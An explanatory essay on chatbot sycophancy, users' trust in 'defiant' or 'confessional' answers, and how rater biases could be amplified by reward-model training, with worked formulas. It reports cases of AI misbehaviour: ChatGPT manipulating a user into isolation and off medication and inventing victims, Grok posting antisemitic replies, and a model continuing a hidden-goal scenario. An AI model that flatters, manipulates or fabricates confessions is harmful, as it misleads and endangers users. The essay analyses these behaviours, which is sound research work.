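A chatbot that agrees with users can seem fake if it also compliments them too much. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Every version opened with a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. Two versions then shifted to the user's side, while the other two kept giving arguments for and against. Within each pair, one version praised the user warmly and the other used a neutral, professional tone.

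Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed that the chatbot's responses felt artificial, that its messages seemed insincere, and that it was pretending in order to please. The researchers reversed these ratings to get a perceived authenticity score out of 7.

| Tone | Shifted to the user's side | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

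Agreeing with the user made the chatbot seem less authentic when it was complimentary, but more authentic when it was neutral. Users who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more, so the researchers conclude that a chatbot could gain more trust than it deserves by quietly adopting the user's opinion.

Attribution theory can explain this pattern. Praise gives users an obvious explanation for the chatbot's agreement, that it is flattering them, so they discount the agreement. Several people who used the complimentary, agreeing version complained of a "yes man". Without praise, users can take the agreement as a response to the strength of their arguments. One man who used the neutral, agreeing version thought it had come round to his view because he was making good points, not because of its programming, although it was instructed to take his side whatever he said.

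The differences are modest (less than half a point) and come from one experiment on a topic that few people feel strongly about. The versions that did not take the user's side gave a balanced account and never argued against the user outright. The experiment therefore compares agreement with balance, and does not show how people would judge a chatbot that told them they were wrong.

Flattery does not always backfire. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people reasoning questions, many of them about physics or probability, and then had them discuss a few with a language model that argued for a particular answer. Of the strategies the researchers identified in these conversations, flattery was the one most closely associated with successful persuasion. The model often argued against an answer the participant had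 already given. A compliment may soften a disagreement, whereas it makes an agreement look insincere. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and the model may have flattered people who were already beginning to agree.

The same experiments show that a model's accuracy has little effect on whether people follow it when they can't check its answers. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently correct model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they never learned the right answers, they followed the wrong model 48% of the time and the correct one 38% of the time, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an official body is hiding something will rarely find out the answer afterwards, so they have to rely on impressions.

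A chatbot can also contradict itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), people got to know a friendly chatbot called Drew, which gave them some misinformation. Drew, a web page or an expert later corrected it. When Drew corrected itself, participants took it as a sign of honesty, and one said it made them trust Drew's other statements more. When the correction came from elsewhere, some decided Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

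Admitting a mistake is the closest thing in these experiments to a statement against the speaker's own interest, since it makes the chatbot look less competent. People seem to have trusted the chatbot more for it, as they did the student who recommended a rival for a scholarship. But the evidence consists of participants' comments, and a chatbot can apologize as easily as it can boast. A developer could train one to admit small errors so that it seems trustworthy about large ones.

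### Defying an authority and defying the listener

These results suggest that people usually trust a chatbot less when it contradicts them, but may trust it slightly more when it contradicts an authority. Only one research team has studied the second case, and its chatbot also partly agreed with the people it talked to.

One hypothesis is that users trust an answer most when it both flatters them and defies an authority. Suppose a man resents his GP for not mentioning the PSA test, and a chatbot tells him that he is right to want it and that the screening committee is wrong. He would enjoy being told he is right, and the criticism of the committee could keep the answer from looking like flattery, because a chatbot willing to contradict a national committee does not sound like a yes-man. He might think he had found an independent expert who happened to agree with him.

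Balance theory suggests another way that contradicting accepted views could increase trust. People like those who share their dislikes, so someone who distrusts a committee may warm to any speaker who criticises it. This would happen even if the user never thought about whether the chatbot was sincere.

Sun and Wang's results suggest that, to be effective, flattery probably has to come from taking the user's side rather than from open praise, which could destroy the impression of independence. "The committee has this wrong" might work better than "What a brilliant question, and how wise of you to doubt the committee", though both take the user's side.

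The hypothesis fits the higher ratings for the models that promoted conspiracy theories, but agreement or novelty could explain those ratings just as well. It is harder to reconcile with Naveed and Fain's results, in which extra agreement did not increase trust. For the hypothesis to hold, criticising an authority would have to increase trust in a way that agreement alone did not.

No experiment described here separately varies whether a chatbot contradicts the user and whether it contradicts the accepted view. Eder and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Sun and Wang varied only the chatbot's stance towards the user. Costello and colleagues varied which side the chatbot took on a conspiracy theory. For someone who leaned towards the theory, the chatbot either agreed with them and contradicted the accepted view, or contradicted them and agreed with the accepted view. To tell which kind of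 contradiction matters, researchers would also need to test an answer that agrees with both the user and the accepted view, and one that contradicts both.

### An experiment that could separate them

Such an experiment is hard to build because the authority's position on any one question is usually fixed. People who disagree with it differ from people who accept it in many other ways, including how much they trust officials. Comparing the two groups would mix up the effect of the answer with the effects of these differences.

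Researchers could get round this by using questions on which respected official bodies in different countries disagree, such as who should have a particular screening test. They would first ask each participant for an opinion, then pick one of the bodies at random and tell the participant what it recommends. Finally, they would show the participant a chatbot's answer, randomly chosen to argue for or against the test. The answer would mention the official recommendation and endorse or reject it, using the same facts and figures in every version.

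For a participant who favours the test, this gives four combinations.

| | Answer endorses the official advice | Answer rejects the official advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agrees with the participant | The body recommends the test, and the chatbot says it is right | The body advises against the test, and the chatbot says it is wrong |
| Answer disagrees with the participant | The body advises against the test, and the chatbot says it is right | The body recommends the test, and the chatbot says it is wrong |

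Both recommendations would be real, so no one would have to read anything false about official advice. Using several questions would ensure that no single body's reputation determined the result.

Another group should read a neutral answer that takes no side. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an affirming chatbot with a neutral one because affirming and challenging people may each have effects of their own. Two of its studies also include a challenging chatbot. Without a neutral group, researchers could not tell whether agreement had raised trust or disagreement had lowered it. They should also ask separately about honesty, accuracy and authenticity. A participant might well think that a chatbot that rejects official advice is more sincere but less likely to be right, and a single question about trust would hide this.

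The experiment would have to be large. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the gap in trust was about 0.09 standard deviations. If each person gives only one rating, a study needs about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. To show that defiance raises trust more when the answer agrees with the listener than when it disagrees, researchers would need about twice as many people in each group, or more than 15,000 across four groups. Having each person rate answers to several questions would considerably reduce the number needed.

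If ratings depended only on whether the answer agreed with the participant, the apparent appeal of defiant answers would be ordinary sycophancy, and whatever reduces sycophancy should reduce it too. If instead rejecting official advice raised honesty ratings, but only when the answer agreed with the participant, the hypothesis above would have passed its first real test.

Defiance might instead raise those ratings equally for everyone, including people who disliked the answer. This would resemble the results for politically incorrect politicians, who seemed harder to influence even to many people whose side they insulted. It would also be clear evidence of contrarian bias, because a random draw decided which answers were defiant, so defiance was no evidence of how honest the chatbot was.

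Attribution theory predicts another outcome. When an answer contradicts both the participant and the official body, neither a wish to please nor deference to authority can explain it, so it should seem the most sincere of the four answers. If people reasoned about chatbots as they did about the would-be astronaut who called himself outgoing, they would rate this answer the most honest, even if few of them wanted to use the chatbot again.

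Finally, rejecting official advice could lower an answer's ratings, especially for accuracy. People who expect health bodies to be right more often than chatbots would have good reason to rate it lower. Such a result would mean that saying "doctors will not tell you this" makes most users trust a chatbot less, and appeals only to those who already distrust doctors.

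## Why do users take "unfiltered" answers for a chatbot's real opinion?

In the experiments above, researchers decided whether a chatbot would defy anyone. In everyday use, people often request the defiance themselves by asking a chatbot to drop the act, and then treat the harsher answer as its real opinion. They believe that the developer made the chatbot polite and that this politeness hides its true views. This belief follows the attribution reasoning that people apply to one another. They can attribute a polite answer to company policy, so they learn little from it about the chatbot's views, whereas a rude answer seems to be given despite that policy.

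### Asking a chatbot to drop the act

Gizmodo's *We Asked ChatGPT to Be Mean* claims that chatbots have "two faces", a corporate-approved one that denies having feelings and a hidden one that appears when a user asks it to drop the act and imagine being human. When the writer asked ChatGPT how it would answer rude users, it gave some mild comebacks. Told to be harsher, it produced insults, including one that described a user as made of "insecurity and Mountain Dew". The article presents these as what ChatGPT wishes it could say, although it ends by calling ChatGPT just a tool.

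Other users ask the chatbot to play a villain. In April 2025, the influencer Alexia Ferrari posted a video in which she asked ChatGPT how it would destroy young minds if it were the devil. It answered that it would use convenience instead of violence and keep people "always scrolling". The video got more than 382,000 likes. The Daily Dot's *‘I’d keep them distracted’* points out that the answer combined familiar complaints from the left and the right, such as misinformation and the decline of the traditional family. When the Daily Dot asked ChatGPT the same question, the answer had many of the same themes.

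Some users ask chatbots directly for a confession. *Asking AI to Confess* (Sykes, 2026) describes an Instagram account that films chatbots answering such requests, and commenters who swear that the AI has finally told the truth. Sykes gave five models a similar prompt, telling them to speak as the system behind social media feeds and admit, in one sentence and without qualifiers, how they keep people too scattered to organise. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek all complied. Three used the word "personalized", and the fourth wrote of "customized grievances". Claude objected that no single system with a motive is behind the feeds, then offered a milder sentence.

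This was one informal run, but the similarity between the answers is hard to explain if each model was revealing a hidden self. Different companies built the four models, and it would be odd if they all had the same secret. A chatbot is also usually a different program from the one that ranks posts in a feed, so most of these models had no role in ranking posts to confess.

Sykes then asked Claude why it had answered so differently, and told it to consult their earlier conversations about his theory of AI. Claude replied that it had judged the truth more valuable than the performance, and that the other models had been sycophantic. This explanation fitted Sykes's theory, but it was also a reply to a leading question. Claude added that on another run it might have played along.

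The consequences can be much worse than a misleading video. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media* recounts a case that The New York Times reported in June 2025. ChatGPT gradually convinced a 42-year-old man named Eugene that he was living in a simulation and had to free the world from it. It told him to stop taking his anti-anxiety medication and stop talking to his friends and family. When he accused it of lying, it admitted it had manipulated him, claimed to have broken 12 other people the same way, and encouraged him to expose the scheme to journalists.

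According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, ChatGPT wrote, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." It also claimed to be going through a "moral reformation", and Eugene came to believe he was responsible for protecting its morality. Part of the admission was true, since ChatGPT had misled him. But a chatbot normally has no access to other people's conversations, so it almost certainly made up the 12 victims. The confession replaced one false story with another in which he again had a special mission.

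Gizmodo reports that other journalists and experts had also heard from people who wanted to blow the whistle on something a chatbot had told them. Other users believe they have found a conscious being inside the chatbot. Futurism's *Across the World, People Say They're Finding Conscious Entities Within ChatGPT* describes a user who had spent months communicating with an "AI presence" that claimed to be sentient.

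### How the request shapes the answer

A language model generates a reply by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next, given all the text so far, including the user's request. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor whose character develops as the conversation goes on. A user who asks the chatbot to drop the corporate mask and be brutally honest is describing a character, a resentful machine that has been keeping its opinions to itself. Such machines are common in fiction, so the model is likely to write what one of them would say. It would produce much the same reply whether or not it had anything to hide.

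*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4. Marks and colleagues, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, had the model continue a passage of its own private reasoning that broke off just before naming a secret goal. Claude filled in "making paperclips" and went on to plan how to hide this. An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training gave it that goal. They think the model supplied the kind of secret that AIs have in stories.

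A chatbot's polite answers and its "unfiltered" ones come from the same process. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the underlying model has no "true authentic voice", though companies give chatbots friendly personas through careful instructions and further training. Users who coax a chatbot into threats or abuse learn that its training text contained such behaviour, but they have not uncovered an agenda.

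They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the player eventually gives up and asks what it was. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, which shows that it had not settled on one at the start. The researchers acknowledge that a chatbot could avoid this by recording its choice in text hidden from the player, and many newer models do write private reasoning before they reply.

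A user could try the same test on a confession. If ChatGPT really had a record of 12 victims, the number should stay the same each time it generated the reply, so a changing number would show that the story was invented. A stable number would prove much less, because a model can repeat a familiar story that isn't true, just as it gave the Daily Dot much the same devil as it gave Ferrari.

No one has shown that a chatbot loses anything it cares about by confessing, either. We believe people who admit to something damaging partly because they have a job, a friendship or their freedom to lose, just as students trusted Bill Johnston more when he gave up a scholarship. ChatGPT had no such stake when it confessed to Eugene. The admission might embarrass OpenAI, its developer, but OpenAI's managers did not decide to make it. ChatGPT was also agreeing with an accusation Eugene had just made, so sycophancy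 alone could explain the reply.

Bayes' rule shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose that a model with a sinister secret would always confess on request, and that a model without one would do so 80% of the time, roughly the rate in Sykes's tiny sample. A user who thought there was a 1% chance of a secret should then raise that to about 1.2% after hearing a confession. A confession would still be weak evidence with different figures, as long as models without a secret confess readily.

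### What interrogators and jurors get wrong

People also confess to things they haven't done. The psychologist Saul Kassin told The Intercept (2026) that police interrogations produce two types of false confession. In a compliant confession, people give in to stress but still know they are innocent. In an internalised one, they come to doubt their own innocence.

The Intercept also describes how Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent a weekend trying interrogation techniques on ChatGPT. He accused it of hacking his email and texting his contacts, which it could not do. ChatGPT denied this, even when he told it that things would go better if it confessed. He then lied to it, as American police are allowed to do to suspects, and said that a named OpenAI employee had found a flaw that let it into his email. He drafted a confession and reworded it until ChatGPT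 accepted it.

In the agreed text, ChatGPT accepted the finding of an OpenAI investigation that a system linked to the chat had sent the messages. This would have been reasonable if the investigation had existed, since a chatbot can't inspect its own servers. Kassin pointed out that ChatGPT doesn't suffer from stress or lack of sleep, and asked who could be safe if even ChatGPT confessed. But people have a strong motive not to confess, which a chatbot that has learned to be agreeable may lack. We therefore learn more from Heaton's experiment about the value of a chatbot's confession than about human weakness.

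Juries often believe false confessions. *Just as I Expected* (Normile and Scherr, 2026) cites research in which 81% of people who falsely confessed and went to trial were found guilty. One likely reason is the tendency, described earlier, to overlook a speaker's situation. Jurors assume that an innocent person would never confess.

Normile and Scherr tested which pressures jurors notice by having 253 people read about the trial of a man accused of murdering his wife and a neighbour. In one version, he confessed after the police had questioned him for six hours. In the other, they questioned him for an hour and a half, but he believed that he could not leave until he confessed. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers rated his likely guilt at 64.2 after the long interrogation and 72.6 after the short one, which they also thought less coercive. They seem to have discounted the confession more for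 the length of the questioning than for his belief that he had to confess to leave. Everyone read about a confession, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the confession added to the ratings.

The pressure on a chatbot is also easy to miss because it lies in the wording of the request. Users who ask for a confession have the full transcript, but typing "tell me the truth" doesn't feel like coercion to them. Someone who sees only a clip of the answer on Instagram doesn't see the request, much as jurors rarely see a whole interrogation.

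Contrary evidence doesn't always undo a confession. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors' Perceptions* describes jury studies in which DNA evidence contradicted a confession. Participants mostly favored the DNA evidence, but guilty verdicts became more common when the prosecution offered a theory that explained it away. People who believe in a chatbot's hidden self can explain away a retraction in a similar way, by concluding that the developer has silenced the chatbot.

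Evidence from outside the conversation is a better guide. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025, and it soon told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. He checked its claims with Gemini, Google's chatbot, and then confronted ChatGPT, which acknowledged that none of it was real. That admission was true, but it was no harder for ChatGPT to produce than the one about 12 victims. Brooks had better grounds for believing it because he had first consulted a source outside the conversation. Another chatbot is not an ideal source, but Gemini gave him enough reason to doubt ChatGPT's claims.

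### Why a bland answer may mislead too

Users are right to suspect that developers shape polite answers. A developer can train a chatbot to say that it has no emotions, or to sound eager and never frustrated. The chatbot would then give the same reply whatever was happening inside it, so "I have no feelings" is no better evidence than an emotional confession. Marks and colleagues warn that this training could backfire, because the model might learn to play an assistant that has feelings and lies about them. For a similar reason, they think a chatbot that must keep its instructions private should say that it can't reveal them rather than pretend ignorance. Developers also train models to avoid or soften some topics, and researchers have measured models suppressing facts they have learned.

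Experts also disagree about whether anything lies behind the persona. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one extreme, the model is an alien agent that wears the assistant as a mask for purposes of its own. Researchers often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. At the other extreme, the model works like an operating system that runs the assistant character and has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour its persona explains.

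Of the views researchers hold, the shoggoth view is closest to the popular belief in a hidden self, but it gives no reason to trust confessions made on request. An agent hiding its aims for strategic reasons would be unlikely to reveal them just because a user asked it to be honest. It might even invent a harmless or absurd secret to satisfy the user.

Marks and colleagues found that a model's preferences can appear outside its usual role. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message, so it was not speaking as the assistant. In the message, the user was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant planning a mass poisoning, which it strongly disfavours. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it generally favoured the result that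 led to its preferred task, while the version from before assistant training usually gave each result about an even chance.

This is better evidence of a leaning than any confession, because nobody had asked the model for an opinion or hinted at the right answer, and the researchers had an earlier version for comparison. The model leaned away from poisoning people, as its usual polite answers would suggest. Checks of this kind matter even when a developer trains a model to be candid. OpenAI has trained a model to report its own misconduct, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, but its researchers still tested those reports on tasks they had designed to make the model lie or cheat.

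### Grok and the instruction to be blunt

A developer can also make a chatbot blunt by telling it to be. Elon Musk's company xAI did this with Grok, which answers questions in an app and replies to posts on the social network X. Like other chatbots, Grok has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's words. xAI publishes Grok prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

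Grok's record before July 2025 gives suspicious users some support. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, X users discovered that February that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it would not name Musk, its owner. Fortune (2025) reports that by May, Grok's prompt included an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

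Musk still complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. That weekend, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt, which were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated".

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt for Grok 3, the version then in use. But the prompt for Grok 4, released the next day, contained a similar permission, as the news site The Decoder noted. Later that week, xAI apologised and blamed an update that had introduced "deprecated code", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

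xAI also named the instructions it held responsible, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. One described Grok as plain-spoken and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. By xAI's account, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. If so, people who took the posts for Grok's uncensored opinions were partly reading other users' opinions repeated back to them.

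Outsiders can't fully check that account. Willison first suspected the published line about politically incorrect claims, and he found that the line about not being afraid to offend never appeared in xAI's published prompts. He also relays an objection from another developer, Ian Bicking, that changing the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. That suggests that Grok's training or a lack of safeguards also played a part. The Decoder reports that xAI's revised prompts soon allowed politically incorrect claims again, but required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

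The instructions changed Grok's political answers as well as its tone. The New York Times asked Grok a set of political questions under different versions of the prompt. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them, according to The Decoder, especially on government and the economy. On social questions such as abortion and discrimination, it still leaned left. A user who asked for Grok's "real" view of economic policy could therefore have got a different answer depending on which version of the prompt was in use. The answers that stayed the same under the new instructions are probably better evidence of what training built into Grok than the boldness of any single reply.

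A forthright-sounding answer from Grok 4 could also be its owner's opinion. When users asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Willison reports that on 15 July xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company.

To fix this, xAI added an instruction that Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This may well have made Grok rely less on Musk. But the instruction itself came from Musk's company, and a reader who finds Grok independent can't tell from its tone whether it has analysed the question or only sounds as if it has because it was told to.

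## How could this bias enter human ratings and the training of models?

xAI made Grok blunt by writing instructions for it. A chatbot could also become defiant without anyone intending it, if raters tend to prefer defiant answers and the reward model learns that preference from their choices. Under the usual mathematics of this process, a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot.

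### From a rater's choice to a score

Developers commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater's chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The reward model learns the scores that best reproduce the raters' choices.

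In this formula, a contrarian bias adds to the score of the reply that sounds defiant. Suppose the official and defiant replies about the PSA test are equally good, but sounding defiant adds 0.4 (a number invented for illustration) to a reply's score. The defiant reply then wins 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%, of comparisons.

Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that raters' errors average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but that a shift in one direction remains. They write about tired or distressed raters and offer a hypothesis without measurements, but the statistical point applies to any shared taste. With a shared bias of 0.4, a million comparisons would only estimate the 60% more precisely. Checking whether raters agree would not expose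 the bias either, because people with the same taste do agree.

### From a score to a habit

In the next stage, the developer adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard result for this trade-off. For any question, the ideal trained model satisfies

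P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(r(answer) / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its starting point. A smaller β lets the model move further.

Suppose the model gives defiant answers 5% of the time before training, and β is 0.1. Dividing the bonus of 0.4 by β gives 4, and exp(4) is about 54.6. Defiant answers therefore get a weight of 0.05 × 54.6 = 2.73, while the other answers keep their weight of 0.95. After training, the defiant share is 2.73 / (2.73 + 0.95), or about 74%.

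The share ends up above the raters' 60% because this kind of training pushes the model towards whichever style scores highest, rather than copying how often raters choose each one. Only the penalty stops the model from using that style every time. Throughout the table, β is 0.1 and the starting share is 5%.

| Contrarian bias | Comparisons the defiant answer wins | Defiant answers after training |
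|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 74% |

Even a bias of 0.1 would more than double the share of defiant answers, and it would be hard to detect. A researcher would need about 3,100 comparisons between equally good answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 52.5% win rate from an even split. Detecting a 60% win rate would take about 190 comparisons.

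The result is just as sensitive to β, because only the bias divided by β matters. With a bias of 0.4, a β of 1 would raise the defiant share from 5% to only 7%, while a β of 0.05 would raise it to 99%.

Some developers use the reward model without retraining the chatbot. They have the chatbot write several answers and show the user the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If 5% of answers are defiant and nothing else affects the score, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 answers will be defiant and a defiant answer will be shown. The size of the bias doesn't matter here, because the top answer is shown however small its lead.

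These calculations describe an idealized case, so the 74% figure is not a forecast. They assume that only style affects the score, that the reward model has learned the raters' bias exactly and applies it equally to every question, and that training reaches the mathematical ideal. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Answers also differ in accuracy and clarity, which can outweigh a small bonus for style. Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and developers stop training before it reaches the ideal. For mathematics and code, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check, which doesn't depend on a rater's impressions.

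The formula can also only multiply the probability of answers the model already gives. A model that never gives defiant answers before training would still never give them afterward, and one that gives them 0.1% of the time would reach about 5%.

Raters' dislike of extreme answers gives less protection against this bias than we might expect. Suppose that one defiant answer in ten is outrageous, such as one that tells a diabetic to stop taking insulin, and that raters almost never choose it. In the 74% example, training would eliminate those answers but still raise the overall defiant share to 72%, as the model learned to be defiant in ways that raters like.

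### What raters reward besides accuracy

The calculations matter only if raters respond to how an answer sounds, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models of the time to answer either assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also marked a subset of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

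The answers that one group of raters found more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores from another group (a correlation of 0.68). Better answers may simply sound more assertive, so this does not prove that tone raised the scores. But tone is a poor guide to what a model knows. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports almost no correlation (0.064) between how assertive a model's text sounded and how certain the model was internally.

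Presentation is also linked to which answers people prefer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. After adjusting for length and other features, it links a typical difference in the amount of bold text to 11% higher odds of winning, and a typical difference in the variety of vocabulary to 17% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, this would mean winning about 53% and 54% of the time. These differences equal about 0.10 and 0.16 on the Bradley–Terry scale, well below the 0.4 in the example above.

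Small effects like these can still change how models rank. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features they had measured, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller dataset of 795 votes, adjusting for style narrowed the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 rating points to 208.

However, Zilinskas and colleagues did not find that the adjusted ranking was a better measure of ability. Bold text may help readers find what they need, in which case it deserves some votes. Similarly, raters who prefer an answer that contradicts official advice are not biased if the answer is right, so a study of defiance has to compare answers that are equally good.

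No published study appears to have directly measured whether raters favour contrarian claims. The closest evidence is about the construction "X rather than Y", which promotes one idea by rejecting another. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found it seven times as often in 2026 papers on language technology as in 2019 ones, and more often still in papers that recent GPT models wrote for the study. The paper also analysed four public collections of ratings, two by people and two by AI judges, and reports that raters favour answers containing the construction, as do public reward models.

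They also found that telling a model to be honest makes it use the construction more. In one dataset, models received a randomly chosen instruction for each answer, such as to be helpful or to be honest, so the instruction probably caused the difference. Part of the effect of telling a model to be honest may therefore be a change in phrasing. But "rather than" usually introduces a rejected method or weaker claim, and rarely a rejected authority, so a rater who likes "a cautious estimate rather than a guess" may not like "doctors will not tell you this".

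Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from judging answers in pairs. A rater sees the phrase in a single answer and gives credit for it, but the data don't record how tiresome it becomes in a long text. The two researchers who labelled examples each found only about one use in ten annoying, but by their estimate about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that would annoy each of them. The same could happen with defiance. A rater who reads "doctors will not tell you this" once may find it refreshing, but a user who sees it in every answer about health would learn that it means nothing.

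### Does training really amplify what raters like?

The best-studied case is sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of the calculation above. They show that light training makes a behaviour more common if answers that show it score higher, on average, than answers that don't. They apply the result to agreeing with a user's false belief, but it holds for any behaviour that an observer can identify in an answer, including defiance.

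Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher for the rest.

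Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made the chosen answer more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and more truthful on the others. A model fully trained with a reward model was more sycophantic overall than the version before that training.

Reward models can also learn to favor features that their raters don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. On average, these features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with a strong reward model's preferences (+0.36). One possible reason is that a feature often appears alongside real quality in the training data. In a sample of that data, for example, when only one of two answers contained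 jargon, raters had chosen it 54% of the time. If defiant answers in a dataset were also more detailed, a reward model could learn to reward defiance even though no rater cared about it.

Training does not always amplify a preference in the data, however. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested an open model, Tülu 3 8B, at three stages of its training. It used "rather than" no more often after preference training than before, although its developers had used one of the datasets in which raters favoured the construction. The model wrote short papers and used the phrase in only a minority of them, so the test could have missed a small rise. The researchers suspect that commercial models use the phrase much more because of their developers' private data and methods, which outsiders can't check.

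### Agreeing with the user against someone else

Raters' preferences for agreement and for defiance need not cancel out, because they can apply to different people. Raters may like a chatbot that agrees with the user and also like one that contradicts an official body, and a single answer can do both.

Suppose agreeing with the user and rejecting official advice each earn a bonus of 0.4, the bonuses are added together, and β is again 0.1. At the start, the model rejects the official advice on the PSA test in 5% of its answers.

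| The user's view of the official advice | Effect of the two biases | Answers rejecting the advice after training |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it is wrong | They add up to 0.8 | 99% |
| Has no view | Only defiance counts | 74% |
| Thinks it is right | They cancel out | 5% |

The biases cancel out for the user who trusts the committee and reinforce each other for the one who resents it. Because a reward model scores each answer together with the question, it can learn this pattern, and the chatbot can learn to infer from the question which user is asking. Real biases may not simply add. If contradicting an authority makes agreement look less like flattery, as in the hypothesis about users' trust, the two biases together could raise an answer's rating by more than the sum of their separate effects.

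A preference for agreement could by itself produce much of the same behaviour. Shapira and colleagues give "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" as an example of a question that reveals the user's view. A chatbot that endorses this view is being sycophantic towards the user while defying climate scientists. A developer who saw a chatbot attacking experts therefore could not conclude that its raters liked defiance.

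Research on models' inner workings also suggests that a chatbot could acquire one of these habits without the other. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity that accompanies agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user. When they strengthened either behaviour by adding its pattern of activity, the other barely changed. If even these closely related behaviours are separate, a habit of contradicting authorities could be separate too. However, the researchers did not test defiance, and their main experiments used simple sums and facts.

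### How raters' politics could change the sign

The bias described so far favours contrarian claims, but raters could also mark them down. In the experiments on censored headlines, liberals found claims about vaccines and COVID-19 less believable when the headline presented them as forbidden. Raters who reacted like that would push a chatbot towards official answers.

In a mixed group, the result depends on which raters are in the majority. If 70% had a bias of 0.4 and 30% had a bias of −0.4, defiant answers would win about 54% of comparisons, and training with a β of 0.1 would raise their share from 5% to 20%. If the proportions were reversed, training would lower their share from 5% to 1%. A developer could therefore change how its chatbot talks about officials by recruiting raters in a different place, without changing its guidelines.

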